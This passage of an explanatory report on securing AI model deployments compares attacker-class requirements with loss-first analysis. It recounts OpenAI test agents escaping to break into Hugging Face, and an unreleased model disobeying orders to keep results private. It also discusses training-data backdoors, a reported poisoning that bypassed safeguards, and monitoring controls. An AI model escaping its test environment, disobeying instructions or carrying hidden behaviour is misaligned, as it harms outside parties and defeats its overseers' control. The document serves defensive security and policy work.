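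The incident partly supports them, since a test network with no route to the outside would have stopped the agents. But a model differs from a human insider in ways that call for different controls. A company can start a thousand copies of a model in minutes, and the copies can exchange messages faster than any person can read them. On the other hand, the company can monitor much of a model's reasoning, which it can't do with an employee.

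Existing laws contain little about models used only inside a company. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum standard for managing them. The article also quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who says the Hugging Face break-in seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

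The same article describes another case in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. The company took the model out of use until it had better safeguards, though no law required it to.

### Attackers who improve

RAND's definitions of its attacker classes can stay the same for years while the attackers in each class become more dangerous, even without AI. For example, Chuang and colleagues used cheaper equipment to attack protected processors, which brought an attack that had required a criminal syndicate's budget (OC3) within an amateur's (OC1).

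If a new tool raised the criminals' score for side-channel attacks from 1 to 2, RAND's rule would move the requirement to protect against these attacks from SL4 to SL3. A company that had done only what SL3 previously required would no longer meet it, even though the company's security had not changed. It might still pass an audit, because the auditor would be using the old checklist.

AI could cause many such changes at once. The UK government now estimates that the capabilities of the best models double every four months, down from eight, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. By RAND's definitions, a state's OC4 operation has ten times as many people as an OC3 criminal group and perhaps twice as much time, or about 20 times as much labour. A criminal group whose productivity doubled every four months would make up that difference in about 17 months, or in almost three years if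 its productivity doubled every eight months.

Real criminals are unlikely to improve that fast, because a model that does better on tests doesn't make its user proportionally more productive. AI also can't provide everything a state has, such as legal protection or the power to intercept communications. A gang might match a state at finding software flaws and still be unable to plant a spy. If so, RAND's single ranking will become less useful, and companies will need to revise the scores for each type of attack separately.

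The Hugging Face incident is some of the best public evidence that AI agents can carry out a long attack. OpenAI concluded that agents working together can defeat the security of "hardened production environments". However, OpenAI was running the agents with some safeguards off, and one of them was a research model that criminals could not rent.

Criminals may soon have something similar. IAPS puts the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier, and people who download such a model can remove its safeguards. An AI company can use this delay to let its newest model attack a copy of its own network and see roughly what criminals may be able to do eight months later. It has to isolate that test much better than OpenAI isolated its own.

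The number of attackers also matters. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs steadily increase the number of people with a reason to acquire an AI capability. If amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance of success, doubling their number from 10 to 20 raises the chance that at least one succeeds from about 65 to 88 per cent, but RAND's scores would stay the same.

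Defenders can use AI too. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. The safeguards on hosted models had blocked its investigation, and a local model also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company.

The simplest way to deal with attacker classes that go out of date is to give every requirement a review date. RAND took a little over two years to turn its 2024 security levels into a detailed checklist for SL3. If capabilities double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. A yearly review would be better, with an earlier one whenever a new model scores much higher on hacking tests.

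### Tampering with the weights

A requirement against theft also does not cover attackers who want to change a model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model could, for example, have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that adds security flaws only when the model recognises software written for the US government. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about future models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without a trigger, though they think current models lack the ability.

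No framework for integrity, which means protecting the weights from tampering, corresponds to RAND's work on theft. Many of the same controls would help, since someone who can't reach the weights can't edit them. But an egress cap, which limits how much data can leave, doesn't stop someone from putting an altered file in. The company needs a different control for that, such as a signed fingerprint of the approved weights that every site checks before loading them.

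A fingerprint detects only changes made after the company approved the model. Banerjee and Aarne think the most important way to tamper with a model comes earlier, through poisoned training data. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a training set had a billion documents, a company that inspected 100,000 of them at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding any of the 250.

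The largest model in that study was less than a seventieth the size of the one in the fictional deployment, so the result may not apply to a model that large. But at least one person has reportedly poisoned a major model from outside. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and training on that text let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1.

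Unlike theft, tampering can be partly reversed, because the company can restore clean weights if it has them. But it can't undo what the model did in the meantime. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario in which a company discovers a backdoor in a popular coding model after nine months, and its customers can no longer trust any of the software the model wrote.

### Starting from losses

Instead of asking who might attack, a company can begin with the outcomes it can't accept. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of this kind that comes from safety engineering, where many accidents have no attacker. It has four main steps:

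1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of the people and machines that control the system, the instructions they give and the information they receive.
3. Find instructions that could cause a loss.
4. Work out why someone or something might give those instructions, and change the design to prevent it.

In the third step, engineers consider four ways an instruction can go wrong. If the instruction is to cut a test machine's network connection, someone might fail to give it when an agent misbehaves, give it to a healthy machine that is serving customers, give it after the agent has already escaped, or restore the connection before finding out what happened.

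Comer and Young used STPA to design their data centre with fixed software and no networking. They started with the steps the data centre had to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and then worked out how the remaining parts had to behave. They consider threat-first methods better for assessing an existing design and loss-first methods better for choosing a design.

They report that the approach helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, but they don't describe a controlled comparison. They departed from the standard method so often that they also needed subject experts and a facilitator. Their exercise still considers attackers, since its stated aim was to protect the data centre against losses caused by a state.

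### The two methods applied to the example deployment

Suppose the owner of the fictional deployment has decided to defend against criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. The second column of the table contains requirements that might follow from a list of their attacks, and the third contains requirements that might follow from asking how each loss could happen. All figures are invented.

| Loss | From the list of attackers | From the loss |
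|---|---|---|
| Someone helps a novice make a weapon by jailbreaking the model | Ten experts need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak | The company can block a known jailbreak at all three sites within a day |
| A rival or criminal gets the model's abilities without its safeguards | A gang with $1 million can't copy the weights | No group of linked accounts can collect more than 1 billion tokens a month unless the company knows who controls it |
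| The model secretly works for someone else | None, if the list covers only theft | Every site checks the weights against a signed fingerprint, and the company records where its training data came from |
| The company's own agents damage another company | None | Agents under test have no route to the internet, and a separate monitor can stop them within a minute |
| Customers lose the service | A thousand hostile accounts can't take more than a tenth of the output | The service can handle 60 per cent of demand after losing a site for any reason |

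The loss-first column would have been more useful before the events of 2026. Its rule about agents applies whether an employee, a hacker or the model itself is trying to get out. A team could have written that rule without predicting the Hugging Face break-in, as long as it counted harm to outsiders as a loss. The rule about linked accounts covers distillation by anyone, although the company would still need a good way to tell which accounts are linked.

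However, the loss-first requirements don't specify how strong most of the protection must be. "No route to the internet" could mean a firewall setting or a shielded building with no outside cable. Since nobody can stop every attacker, the company needs something like RAND's classes of attacker to choose between these options. Without a named attacker, a team could stop after one control or keep adding them indefinitely, depending on how cautious it is.

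A loss-first analysis can miss things too. If nobody identifies tampering as a loss, later steps are unlikely to add it. The people drawing the diagram might also leave out a shared server because they consider it background. A list of attacker methods based on real cases is a good check against these omissions, because it includes methods the designers might not have considered.

The two methods therefore complement each other. It makes sense for the company to start with the losses to decide what its requirements must cover, and to use attacker classes to set how strong each requirement should be. It can then check whether any requirement would stop each of RAND's 38 attack vectors. If none would stop a given vector, the design probably has a gap.
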